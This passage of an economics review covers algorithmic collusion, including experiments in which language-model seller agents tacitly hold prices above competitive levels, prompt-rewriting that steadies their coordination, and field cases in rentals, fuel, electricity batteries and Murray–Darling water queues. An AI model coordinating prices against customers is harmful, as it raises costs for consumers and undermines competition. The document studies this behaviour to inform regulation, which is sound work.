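In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers used the cheapest current models from four companies, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. The market was a four-seller version of Calvano and colleagues' game, with instructions based on Fish and colleagues' first version. The agents could see the last 20 rounds and keep short notes. Lee ran every combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was €1.33 and the monopoly price €2.05:

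| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Profit gain index |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | €1.91 | 0.79 |
| All Gemini | €2.29 | 0.72 |
| All DeepSeek | €1.51 | 0.24 |
| All GPT | €2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | €2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | €1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | €1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | €1.41 | 0.02 |

A low profit index doesn't always mean that sellers are competing. The GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sellers and customers. Prices also stayed high in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, at the opening level of €3.00. Each seller in those runs earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents' notes described a stable, cooperative arrangement.

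Lee's results suggest that the choice of model explains much of the apparent conflict over how many sellers can sustain high prices. Four DeepSeek sellers charged 13% more than the competitive price, while four Claude sellers charged 44% more. Keppo and colleagues found a similar increase of 11% with a different DeepSeek model. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the experiments also differed in their instructions and in how much the models reasoned.

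Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Averaged over all the mixtures, profits did not differ significantly from those in single-model markets. Pairs that included Gemini tended to earn more than their two models' averages would suggest, probably because Gemini always opened at €3.00 and stopped lowering its price while it was still high. Profits were close to competitive in the market with one agent from each model. This is the best-supported effect of mixing, since none of the effects for pairs is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

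The seller that keeps the price up doesn't necessarily gain most from it. In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged €1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers €1.79, but the profit gain index was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.87 for DeepSeek. When a competitor newly undercut them after the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude lowered their prices only about a fifth of the time. High prices can last even when sellers rarely punish undercutting, although a competitor that explored more would probably discover that it could undercut safely.

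*Institutional AI* (2026) compared three pairs of identical models with three mixed pairs in a market where firms choose quantities. According to Lee, the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the identical ones. The design builds on an experiment by Lin and others in which two firms could each make two products. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Mobile operators might divide the regions of a spectrum sale similarly. But the firms in that experiment had an obvious way to divide the market, because each had a cost advantage in one product. Bidders that valued every region equally would find it harder to settle on a division.

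### Instructions that another model rewrites

Fish and colleagues wrote their own instructions, but a company might let software improve them. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had two GPT-5.2 agents compete as sellers for 30 rounds in each of four markets. Another model then read the complete records and rewrote the strategic advice given to both agents. The advice had to be general and could not include specific prices. Tian repeated the process three times.

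The advice grew more detailed with each revision and eventually included keeping a steady discount relative to the competitor, following its price increases and avoiding identical prices. The agents' prices became steadier and their profits more even, including in markets that the rewriting model hadn't seen. Total profit didn't change significantly.

Tian's main evidence of better coordination is that each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn under monopoly pricing. This can happen without any increase in total profit. If the monopoly level is €10 each, sellers earning €12 and €4 are a combined €8 away from it, while sellers earning €8 each are a combined €4 away, though both pairs earn €16 in total. Customers may pay much the same in both cases. Sharing profits more evenly could still help collusion last, because neither seller would have as much reason to be dissatisfied,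 but Tian didn't test what happens when one cheats.

The aim of the rewriting was to raise combined profit, and both sellers received the same advice. This resembles a supplier advising two competitors using both companies' records. If two owners improved their instructions separately, the process might instead favour undercutting, because the seller with the more competitive instructions earned more in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

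### When firms choose quantities

A holder of water or permits usually decides how much to sell, so experiments in which agents choose quantities are more relevant than those in which they choose prices. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), each firm chooses how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its own costs. Total output determines the price. The agents have access to total output and their own past results, but not to the formula that links output to price.

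Language models made close to the most profitable choices against scripted competitors, and GPT-4 did particularly well. When the models competed with each other, they produced less than the competitive quantity and the price rose. Deshpande and Jacobson report prices of up to 200% of the competitive level in their introduction, but up to 200% above it in their abstract, so the highest price was either two or three times the competitive one.

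They argue that the agents weren't simply making mistakes. The agents' investment decisions, which affected only their own costs, were much closer to the best choice than their output decisions, which affected everyone's price. In markets with firms of different sizes, small firms produced about the competitive quantity or more, while medium-sized and large firms held back, so a fixed habit of producing little is an unlikely explanation. This pattern doesn't establish that the firms expected retaliation, because an agent might notice that lower output tends to go with higher prices and never test whether it could gain by producing more.

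The pattern is similar to Hahn's model of permits, in which a large seller has more reason than a small one to withhold some. But the competitive benchmark already accounts for each firm's influence on the price, so the large firms were restricting output further than their market power would justify. If language-model agents behaved this way in water markets, the effect would come mainly from a few large holders.

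### Fixed supply and a deadline

The agents in these studies never had a limited stock of rights that they could use, sell or store until a deadline. The pricing agents could serve every customer in every round. The sellers in the double auction had a new lot to offer each round, so they never had to decide whether to sell now or wait for a shortage. They knew which round would be the last, but Agrawal and colleagues didn't compare this with an open-ended market.

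The reinforcement-learning agents in Friedrich and colleagues' airline experiment colluded despite the deadline, but language models may respond to a deadline differently. A language model may have learned the theoretical argument for competing before a deadline and start undercutting as the season ends. It may also have learned how traders corner a market, and so hold its permits until other firms are desperate.

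Slow trading offers little protection against high prices. Most of the markets in Lee's experiment that settled on a stable price did so within about 30 rounds, or roughly one irrigation season of weekly trading. But demand in that experiment never changed, whereas a water market can go from plenty to shortage within a season. Fish and colleagues still found high prices after adding small random changes in demand, but a drought is a much larger change.

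A thin market may also expose weaknesses in the models. In the trading experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, models that didn't reason before answering hardly reduced their orders when each order moved the price more. They traded far too heavily in thin markets, which looked like fierce competition, while orders of nearly the same size in deeper markets looked like collusion. GPT-5.5, which did reason, stayed close to the competitive level in both. An irrigator using a weaker model might therefore lose money by moving the price against itself. In a busier zone, an investigator might mistake the same trading pattern for collusion.

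Researchers could test agents in the permit market described earlier, in which a large firm holds 60 permits, a group of small firms holds 40, and both sides need 50. It is too late to cut emissions, and the penalty is €200 per missing permit. The researchers could run the market first with one agent selling the ten spare permits, then with several agents that each have ten to spare, and compare how close the asking price gets to €200. A high price would show market power in the first case and would be a sign of collusion in the second, where each seller could supply the whole shortage.

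## Field studies of pricing and bidding software in use

Researchers studying a real market usually see only the prices, whereas in a simulation they also know which program set each price and can calculate the competitive benchmark. A rise in real prices after firms adopt software can have several causes. Learning programs may have begun to collude, simple rules that match rivals' prices within minutes may have made price cuts pointless, or competitors may have bought their software from one supplier that draws on data from all of them.

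### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but researchers had no record of which stations adopted it or when. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from abrupt changes in measures such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it followed a rival. Clark and Ershov, two of the paper's authors, explain in a 2023 summary that a station counted as an adopter if at least two of four such measures shifted within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

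A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software just as its local market becomes more profitable. The team therefore predicted which stations would adopt from adoption across each brand, which reflects decisions at headquarters more than conditions at any one station.

Adopting pricing software did not raise margins at petrol stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. Bichler and colleagues put the increase for pairs of stations at 28%. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, that would add almost 3 cents, or about 2% of a pump price of €1.50.

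If the software had only improved demand forecasts, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the comparison is good evidence that the software weakened competition. It doesn't establish that the programs learned to collude, because a simple rule that matches rivals' prices would also have no effect at stations without competitors.

In working versions of the study, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which seems to suggest that the programs were learning. But a station that changes its price ten times a day sets only 3,650 prices in a year, while Calvano and colleagues' agents needed about 850,000 rounds to learn. Any programs that learned to collude must have learned much faster, or from many stations at once. Managers may also have spent the year adjusting the settings.

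People can learn to coordinate in a similar way. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the rules for the country's main electricity market, cites a study of petrol retailers in Perth by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos. Tacit collusion there raised margins by up to 57% between 2010 and 2015, after BP began leading price increases that the others followed. In Germany, the researchers could tell that pricing had changed, but not which program a station used or whether that program learned.

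### Price matching in online shops

By 2015, algorithms helped set prices for about a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon, according to an estimate that Bichler and colleagues cite. Many sellers use repricing software, a scripted agent that adjusts a price whenever a competitor's price changes.

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay followed the hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers. Some retailers could change prices every hour, others only once a day or once a week. The faster ones charged less for the same products, but using a model fitted to the data, Brown and MacKay estimated that the difference in speed raised average prices by about 5% compared with a market in which all five set their prices at the same time.

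A fast competitor can keep prices up by quickly matching any cut. Suppose a slow seller pays €6 for a product and sells 100 a week at €10, earning €400. If it cut the price to €9 and its competitor did nothing, it would sell 150 and earn €450. If the competitor's software matched the cut within an hour, the slow seller might sell only 105 and earn €315. It therefore leaves the price at €10.

As in tacit collusion, sellers are deterred from cutting prices by the response they expect, but here the software follows a fixed rule and does not learn. Such rules are easy to adopt. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could, with one click, use a rule that copies the competitor's last move. Software companies often market this rule as "price matching".

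Simple rules can also raise prices by mistake. The AEMC describes two Amazon sellers of a biology textbook in 2011. One charged 1.27 times its competitors' average price, and the other charged 0.9983 times the lowest competing price. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost $23 million. Neither seller could profit at that price because nobody would pay it, although the AEMC presents the case as algorithmic collusion.

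A price-matching rule would work less reliably in a water market. A seller with a fixed allocation can match a price cut only while it has water left, and its competitors must be able to see its asking price. Where irrigators negotiate privately, there are no visible prices for the rule to match.

### Rental software and the shared supplier

In the United States, many competing landlords take advice on rents from the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected the software's adoption dates by hand from company announcements, industry surveys and social media. They combined these with yearly rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. YieldStar, owned by RealPage, and its competitor LRO dominated the market until late 2017.

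Rental pricing software benefited tenants during the recession of 2008 to 2010, when buildings that used it charged less than similar buildings nearby and filled more flats. In the recovery, buildings that used it charged more and had more vacancies. Calder-Wang and Kim attribute the lower rents to the software detecting changes in demand sooner than managers did.

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same product, adopters charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. If the software only responded faster to demand, their rents and occupancy should have risen or fallen together. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so the researchers also modelled how tenants in ten cities choose a home. They used the model to test whether landlords' prices better fitted maximising profits separately or jointly.

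Joint maximisation fitted the data better among users of the same product, but there was no significant evidence of it between users of YieldStar and users of LRO. Rents differed by an average of $25 per home each month, or about $1.3 billion a year across the 4.2 million homes using such software, although the paper's total is $1.5 billion.

The contrast between the two products suggests that the higher rents came from the supplier. Yet Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy from RealPage's purchase of LRO in December 2017. This could mean that there was no coordination for the merger to extend, but RealPage kept the two systems separate, so the merger was a weak test.

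The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates a larger cost, $70 a month for each affected home. Its model assumes that users of the software coordinate, so the figure is not independent evidence that they do.

Neither estimate shows what the software was set to maximise. A landlord who raises rent alone loses tenants to neighbouring buildings, but loses fewer if those buildings raise their rents too. Calder-Wang and Kim could not establish whether RealPage's calculations used tenants' response to an increase at one building or at all of them. Yearly rent data also can't show whether landlords retaliated against rent cuts.

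Pooled data can change rents even if landlords compete, because each one knows more about demand. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to separate this effect from collusion. They work out which rents could arise from competition in a single round, whatever the landlords knew. Rents outside that range would require landlords to expect punishment later. Their preliminary abstract describes the method but gives no results.

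RealPage's clients reportedly accept 80% to 90% of the rents its software recommends. Because a manager still approves them, the software isn't a trading agent in the strict sense. The case suggests that human approval gives limited protection if people nearly always accept the recommendation.

### Batteries in Australia's electricity market

Electricity markets are the closest comparison to markets in tradable rights. In Australia's National Electricity Market, a regulated uniform-price auction sets a price in each region every five minutes. Ten companies produced almost 80% of the electricity in 2023, according to the Australian Energy Market Commission. A battery owner, like an irrigator with a seasonal allocation, must decide whether to sell a limited stock now or keep it for later.

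Batteries offer electricity in up to ten price bands. Their owners fix the prices the day before, but can move quantities between bands until shortly before each auction. Software makes most of these changes, known as rebids. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) studied 52 large batteries from April 2025 to February 2026 and used public sources to identify the software supplier of 42. Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic ran about two-thirds of the capacity of those 42 batteries.

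Batteries with the same software tended to rebid at the same times. This tendency grew after July 2025, when the market operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region had stored. The table gives average correlations in rebid timing, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match:

| Pair of batteries | Before the change | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.216 | 0.354 |
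| Same software, different regions | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different software, same region | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different software, different regions | 0.050 | 0.035 |

Similar bids don't prove collusion, because programs with the same forecasts will often make the same choice. Eschenbaum therefore looked for evening intervals when a battery had left some electricity unsold by offering it above the market price. He lowered part of that offer to the market price and recalculated the auction with a replica of the operator's software. He then compared the owner's gain, after allowing for the value of keeping the energy for later, with the effect on other owners' batteries that used the same bidding software.

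Suppose the lower offer would earn the owner an extra A$100 but reduce the market price, costing the other owners A$150. An owner interested only in its own profit would make the change. A program that gave the others' profit a weight of λ would hold back if

100 − 150λ ≤ 0,

which means that λ must be at least two-thirds. Eschenbaum estimated the value of λ between 0 (no weight on the others' profit) and 1 (full weight) that best explained the missed opportunities.

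The estimated weight on other owners' profits was close to 1 when one supplier's software ran roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. Below 30%, including this weight hardly improved the explanation of the batteries' offers. Above 70%, too few intervals involved several owners to test this reliably. By holding back, these batteries cost consumers an estimated A$5.5 million a year. This estimate comes from changing one battery's offer at a time and assuming that no other bidder responds.

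Ordinary market power is an obvious alternative explanation. *Charge, discharge, dominate*, an article on the Australian energy news site RenewEconomy, reports that battery owners increasingly use market power to raise their revenue. But the test counted the effect on all of an owner's batteries in the region, so an owner holding back to benefit its other batteries would not look like a colluder. An owner with power stations might also want a higher price, so Eschenbaum repeated the test with 500 groups of batteries that used different software but had similar numbers and capacity. None of these groups explained the missed opportunities as well as the batteries that shared a software supplier.

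The evidence for a supplier effect is strong, but less complete than an estimate near 1 suggests. Even with full weight on the other owners' profits, the model reduces the squared size of the unexplained gains by no more than about a third. Hidden costs could also account for some of the restraint. In one range of Fluence's market share, an unobserved cost of A$8 per megawatt-hour would explain the result equally well. That is below the A$11 Eschenbaum uses to gauge error in his estimates of the value of stored energy, although he states in his conclusion that the required cost exceeds A$11 in every range.

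The test also can't identify what the software was programmed to maximise. A supplier could have designed it to protect all its clients' profits, but the effect may be unintended. If batteries with the same software usually offer more at the same time, a program that learns from market data may attribute the whole fall in price to its own offer. It would then hold back more than is best for its owner, even if nobody had programmed it to help the others.

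### What regulators have found

Regulators have warned about automated bidding in Australia's wholesale electricity market but have not measured any resulting harm. In a 2024 staff paper, the AEMC considered the market vulnerable to algorithmic collusion because generators bid against one another 288 times a day, know a great deal about one another and face customers who barely respond to price. It also noted that many generators have less incentive to collude because they sell electricity in advance at a fixed price, so they gain less when the auction price rises. RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* reported no overt evidence of AI systems colluding over battery trading.

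The Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) reported that automated bidding accounts for the vast majority of rebids by batteries and renewable generators. The regulator acknowledged that automated bidding has "numerous benefits" but warned that it could lead to undesirable market outcomes without safeguards. It expects firms that share a supplier to bid independently, based on their own equipment and commercial aims. The bulletin makes no finding on whether the software has caused harm.

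The AEMC advised against publishing information that reveals competitors' ability to store electricity. Eschenbaum's results suggest that such a restriction might make battery offers less profitable. After the July 2025 change, the share of sampled battery intervals in which a different energy offer would have earned at least A$1 more fell from 21.7% to 8.8%. The earlier period covered only three months, so the season may explain part of the improvement. A register that published how much water each irrigator had left could involve the same trade-off, improving decisions but making coordination easier.

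Even the role of the software is hard to observe. In its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), Fluence opposes requiring firms to disclose whether an automated bidder made a rebid, arguing that a human trader often changes a setting and the algorithm then carries out the rebid. Fluence has a commercial interest in this argument, but a simple label would reveal little about who made the decision. Eschenbaum, by contrast, thinks owners rarely override the software because the calculations are too complex.

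In a thin market, one software supplier could easily reach the 30% share at which Eschenbaum found restraint. If five equally large irrigators sold water in a closed river zone, a software supplier with two of them as clients would handle 40% of the supply. However, the 30% threshold may not apply to water, and it would be hard to test. Eschenbaum's main test used 15,882 observations of individual batteries. Five sellers trading once a week would take about 61 years to produce that many, and spectrum auctions happen even less often.

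The Australian Energy Regulator suggests that firms log the inputs, decision logic and result of each automated bid. In water or permit markets, investigators could use similar logs to find out which program placed an order and what instructions it had. They would still need a model to estimate what the price would have been without the program.

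## Water: automated applications in the Murray–Darling Basin

Software has already affected who gets to trade in the thin water market of the Murray–Darling Basin, where irrigators and investors compete for permission to move water allocations from one river zone to another. For years the authorities gave permission to whoever applied first, and some applicants automated their applications to get ahead. Since late 2024, Victoria, later joined by New South Wales, has awarded the most sought-after trade openings by random draw, so the two systems can be compared.

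### Why only some water can cross

A water allocation can move between zones instantly, before any water does. *Improving access to water allocation trade between zones* (2026), published jointly by WaterNSW, New South Wales's state-owned water corporation, and DEECA, Victoria's environment department, explains that authorities cancel the allocation in the seller's zone and issue a new one in the buyer's. This creates an obligation to supply water from the seller's river to the buyer's, which river operators meet later. Without limits, traders could commit the operators to deliver more water than a channel can safely carry.

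The Barmah Choke, a naturally narrow stretch of the Murray, is the best-known bottleneck. According to Shepparton News (2024), the trade restriction there protects both the river environment and deliveries to existing right-holders. Downstream trade usually opens in July, at the start of the water year, and again when upstream trades create capacity. Trade out of the Murrumbidgee closes when the water owed from that river reaches 100,000 megalitres (ML).

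The main worry on the Goulburn is damage to the river. In its interim report of June 2020, the ACCC found that harmful flows (above 940 ML a day) occurred on 33% of summer and early autumn days since mid-2017, compared with 9% between 1987 and 2011. In July 2022, Victoria brought in a new limit on trade from the Goulburn to the Murray.

Unlike most Californian water districts, a Murray–Darling zone can lose access to its trading partners for months. For much of the second half of 2019, the Barmah, Goulburn and Murrumbidgee trade routes were all closed at once. Prices in the separated zones then diverge. *Water markets report* (2024), by the consultancy Ricardo, puts the average allocation price in 2023–24 at A$45 per ML in the New South Wales Murray above Barmah and A$94 in the South Australian Murray.

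An owner who moved 1,000 ML between those zones would have gained about A$49,000, and an online application cost A$53.80 in 2025–26. At the same price gap, the 56,039 ML of room that opened at Barmah in July 2024 was worth about A$2.7 million. These figures use yearly average prices, so the gap on the day may have been quite different. The authorities charged nothing for the room itself, so whoever got it kept the gain.

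Most applicants to trade water from the Goulburn to the Murray already have an account to send it to. In November 2024, trades between related parties made up 92% of the volume in eligible applications, nearly always at a price of zero. An owner can move water to its own downstream account, then use it on a crop or sell it there. Applicants therefore compete for access when trade opens, and they have no common price to raise or lower.

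### The race to the front of the queue

Under first-in, first-served access, the authority announced an opening time and processed applications in the order they arrived until no trading capacity remained. The Victorian Water Register's *Manual processing of online trades from Goulburn to Murray* (2018) shows that brokers already had an application programming interface (API) through which their software could send applications directly to the state's register of water rights. Ordinary users filled in a form on the My Water website, and brokers had their own version, the Broker Portal.

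The register could also decide applications automatically. The Victorian Water Register's *Electronic submission of an application or a feasibility check* describes a system that approves an application and moves the allocation if the data are in order, and otherwise refuses it and charges the fee. A broker can prepare an application and check the likely outcome beforehand, and then only has to send it at the right moment, which a simple script can do faster than a person.

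In 2020, the ACCC wrote that first-in, first-served access had led to a technological "arms race". A limited number of participants had the skills and money to use digital technology to get to the front of the queue and gain most of the benefit. Country News' *ACCC water report validates concerns* quoted Richard Anderson, chair of the Victorian Farmers Federation's water council, as saying the professionals "don't give the average irrigator a chance".

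A more specific allegation concerned New South Wales, which opened trade from the Murrumbidgee at 10 am and took applications by email or fax. GoFarm Australia, an agricultural company, told the inquiry that automated programs could collect data to work out when a limit would open, then submit several applications for different volumes. The ACCC said it had preliminary concerns about the process and would investigate. At that stage, it had not found that anyone had used programs in this way.

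According to WaterNSW and DEECA, a key finding of the ACCC's 2021 final report was that a small, well-resourced group had an advantage. The report recommended a new agency to oversee trading, and market manipulation and insider trading have since been banned in the Basin. But the ACCC's main complaint about the queue was that its rules rewarded expensive technology.

Later figures fit that complaint. The Victorian Water Register's *Goulburn to Murray Post Trade Opening Report* (2024) records that applications sent through the Broker Portal accounted for 95.2% of the approved volume in October 2023, 99.97% in December 2023 and 99.9% in July 2024, which left very little for irrigators using the public website.

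Scripts are probably only part of the explanation. Brokers could send several applications in one batch, and the two portals handled payment differently, which may have slowed other users down. At Barmah in July 2024, Victoria refused 19 applications because the seller's account held too little water. The Victorian Water Register's *July 2024 Barmah Choke trade summary* (2024) notes that some of these were duplicates, which either a program or an anxious person might have sent.

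The evidence suggests that applicants used scripts to submit quickly, but it does not show that any of them used a learning agent. A program that waits for a published time and sends a prepared form has little to learn. If a person has already chosen the volume and approved the application, the program is not even a scripted trading agent. There is also no evidence of collusion. These applicants spent money on technology to beat one another, whereas colluding applicants could have taken turns applying first and avoided the expense.

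### From a race to a random draw

By July 2024, Victoria was collecting applications during a half-hour window and processing them by hand, but still in the order they arrived. On 15 October 2024, the register failed while receiving applications for the next Goulburn opening. The state approved none of them and refunded the fees. WaterNSW and DEECA attribute the failure to more traffic than the system could handle.

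Victoria reran the opening on 14 November with a different rule. Applicants had five hours to apply, and officials then put the eligible applications in random order while an ACCC representative watched. Staff worked through the list the next day. The change made access fairer, but its immediate purpose was to keep the register running. A year later, Victorian Water Register (2025) still described it as an interim solution.

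In July 2025, the two states extended random ordering to Barmah, as the Victorian Water Register had announced in its *July 2025 trade openings update* (2025). A year earlier, they took turns processing applications from two separate queues, but they now merge the lists. Under the Register's published procedure, a spreadsheet gives each application a random number between 0 and 1, and staff process the applications from the smallest number to the largest. The window now lasts seven hours, and an application sent in the last minute has the same chance as one sent in the first.

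The table shows four openings for trade from the Goulburn to the Murray. The figure for July 2024 includes all applications, and the others include only those eligible for the draw.

| Opening | Order of processing | Volume offered (ML) | Applications | Approved | Volume requested per ML offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | first-in, first-served | 84,862 | 99 | 23 (23%) | 2.8 |
| November 2024 | random | 45,855 | 416 | 82 (20%) | 4.9 |
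| October 2025 | random | 31,523 | 203 | 98 (48%) | 2.2 |
| July 2026 | random | 112,828 | 286 | 282 (99%) | 1.1 |

The first random draw ended the brokers' advantage. Applications through the Broker Portal succeeded 20% of the time and those through My Water 19%, and the Broker Portal's share of the approved volume fell to 63%. Access also spread to more accounts. In July, 23 applications from 19 selling accounts were approved for a total of 84,835 ML, an average of about 3,700 ML each (Victorian Water Register, 2024). In November, 35 selling accounts succeeded although there was about half as much room, and the average approval was about 550 ML. One owner can have several accounts, so these counts don't measure how many people benefited.

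Approval rates are weaker evidence because they also vary with the size of applications and depend heavily on total demand. WaterNSW and DEECA point out that 34% of Goulburn applications succeeded in the first year of random ordering, compared with 27% in 2023–24. But the same available volume allows more approvals when each applicant asks for less. In July 2026, applicants requested barely more than the available volume, so almost everyone succeeded and the order hardly mattered.

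Barmah's approval rate rose from 37% under the old system in 2024 to 41% in the first random draw. In July 2026, with the draw still in place, only 62 of 214 eligible applications (29%) succeeded, according to the Victorian Water Register (2026). The volume offered had fallen to 24,121 ML.

Victoria set the next Goulburn trade opening for 16 October 2026, again with an independent observer from the ACCC. The Victorian Water Register (2026) expected capacity for only about 5,000 ML of trade. If applicants requested as much as they had a year earlier, at most one in every 14 ML requested could be transferred. The state also moved the application window to the first business day after it announced new seasonal allocations, so that the water would already be in people's accounts.

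### Splitting an application

A random draw removes the advantage of applying quickly, but applicants can still choose how many requests to send. Victoria does not limit the number, although applicants pay a fee for each request, even if it fails.

Suppose there is room for 100 ML and ten applicants each ask for 100. Whoever comes first takes everything, so each applicant expects 10 ML on average. Now one of them sends ten requests for 10 ML instead. There are 19 requests in the draw. If one of the nine large requests comes first, it uses up the room. If one of the ten small ones comes first, only 90 ML is left, which is too little for any of the large requests, and the remaining small ones all succeed. The applicant who split therefore expects

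100 × 10/19 ≈ 53 ML,

and each of the others expects about 5.

This calculation depends on the authority refusing in full any request larger than the remaining room. WaterNSW's *Barmah Choke trade* confirms the rule with a sample queue. With 50 ML left, the authority refuses a request for 100 ML, then approves later requests for 7, 30, 10, 2 and 1 ML.

At a price gap of A$49, the extra 43 ML would be worth about A$2,100, while the nine additional fees would total A$484. The other applicants would soon notice. If all ten split their requests in the same way, each would again expect 10 ML, and together they would have paid an extra A$4,842 in fees. The water would be shared more evenly, however, with about seven of the ten receiving some on average instead of one taking it all.

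Applicants adapted at the first opportunity. They submitted 99 applications from 63 selling accounts in July 2024 and 424 from 99 accounts in November. The median request fell from 1,000 ML to 325 ML, and the published queue includes at least 13 Broker Portal requests for exactly 50 ML with similar identification numbers. The queue doesn't name the accounts, but one applicant or broker probably sent many of these requests.

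### Why the official assessment calls the gain marginal

Frontier Economics, the consultancy that assessed the Goulburn and Barmah openings for WaterNSW and DEECA, gives an example in which splitting a request in two raises the applicant's expected volume by half. The opening has room for 1,000 ML, one applicant wants all of it, and two others want 500 ML each. The first applicant expects 333 ML from a single request, but 500 ML from two requests for 500 ML each. Frontier argues that with hundreds of applications, the gain shrinks and may be only marginal.

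A larger example supports the argument. With 50,000 ML of room and 400 other requests for 500 ML each, the same applicant expects 247 ML from one request for 1,000 ML and 249 ML from two requests for 500 ML. The gap is small because the refusal rule matters only near the end of the queue, when little room is left. Until then, both approaches have the same expected result.

But a large number of applicants isn't enough by itself. Suppose 100 applicants each ask for 100 ML when there is room for 5,000 ML. Each would get 50 ML on average. An applicant that splits its request into ten will get the full 100 ML more than 99% of the time, because its small requests can fit into the last bit of room, which is too small for anyone else's. The gain becomes small when many other applicants also send small requests and compete for that room.

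That was the situation in November 2024. Requests ranged from 3.8 ML to almost 5,900 ML, and every request staff reached fit within the remaining room until only 0.1 ML was left, so nobody gained from the refusal rule in that draw. Splitting could still make an applicant's result more predictable, since ten chances at 100 ML are less risky than one chance at 1,000 ML.

A cap on each seller's total further limits the splitting tactic. The requests from any one account can't add up to more than the allocation available in it when the window opens, so someone with 200 ML can enter two requests for 100 ML, but a third is ineligible. Without the cap, that person could enter the same 200 ML fifty times and buy fifty chances for A$53.80 each.

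A loophole in the first draw let applicants request to trade more water than their accounts held. Some asked to trade an account's remaining balance in addition to their other requests from it. In the Victorian Water Register's example, an account with 100 ML could have requests totalling 190 ML in the draw. Eligible requests totalled 222,672 ML, although the sellers could have traded only about 185,000 ML. Since July 2025, requests for the remaining balance have been ineligible.

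The cap applies to accounts, so a large holder can still enter more volume than a small one. A trader can also buy water within the zone beforehand and use it to enter more requests. Frontier considered limiting the size of each application but concluded that applicants would get around the limit by splitting their applications. It thought limits on each person or account would probably break the Basin's trading rules, which allow restrictions only for physical or environmental reasons.

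Software could still help an applicant calculate how many requests to split an application into and fill in the forms. In the example with 100 ML of room, a hundred requests for 1 ML would raise the expected volume to about 92 ML, but the fees would exceed the water's gain in value. A reinforcement-learning agent would struggle to learn this from experience, because the Goulburn has only three scheduled openings a year. Such an agent would also be unnecessary, since a spreadsheet or a language model could do the arithmetic.

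The experience with the draw is relevant mainly to schemes that give out scarce rights free of charge in the order people apply. The draw has no direct counterpart in the EU's permit auctions or most spectrum sales, where bidders compete on price.

### Five ways to share the room

In April 2026, WaterNSW and DEECA published an assessment of five methods, with Frontier covering the Goulburn and Barmah and Ricardo the Murrumbidgee:

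| Method | Who does best | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| First-in, first-served | applicants with the fastest systems | unequal access and overloaded computers |
| Random order | applicants drawn early, especially those with more water to enter | some gain from splitting |
| Blind auction | the highest bidders | cost and complexity |
| Share of volume requested | applicants with the most water in their accounts | many small trades of uncertain size |
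| Share of entitlement | entitlement holders who opt in | probable breach of trading rules |

The consultants recommended random ordering for all three rivers. It was already working on two of them, was easy to explain and needed no new law. They also argued that the water could still reach the farms that valued it most. Once an allocation has crossed into a new zone, its owner can resell it there for a small fee, so the choice of method mainly determines who keeps the price gap between zones.

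That argument is weaker if one trader takes most of the room and so gains power over the price in the new zone. Random ordering makes this harder, because the trader would need to hold a large share of all the water entered in the draw. Under the old rule, the fastest applicant could hope to fill an opening before anyone else got in.

In the blind auction, each applicant would have stated a price per ML without seeing the other bids. The authority would have approved applications from the highest bid down, and each winner would have paid its own bid. Frontier thought this might give fairer access than a random draw, since neither speed nor the size of a holding would decide the outcome. But the auction would need new payment systems and possibly new legislation. Smaller irrigators would have to estimate what access was worth, and might bid too little to win or pay more than the price gap.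 Farmers disagreed about auctions, and many said their view depended on whether the revenue would go towards lower water bills.

Frontier chose this format because it seemed easier to explain than a uniform-price auction. But the chosen format is a kind of first-price auction, and Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulated learning agents settled on low bids in first-price auctions.

The ACCC had suggested a more ambitious system in 2021, in which an independent body would match the sellers asking the least with the buyers offering the most. WaterNSW and DEECA did not assess it, saying it would require a costly overhaul and stop people moving water between their own accounts. That would be a serious drawback because much of the volume passes between related parties.

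Sharing the room in proportion to requests would make it pointless to split them, because ten small requests would get the same total as one large one. But everyone would have a reason to request all the water in their account, and the largest holders would get the most. Staff would have to process every application, often for a small volume. A seller who had agreed to deliver 100 ML at a fixed price wouldn't know how much of it could cross until after the window closed.

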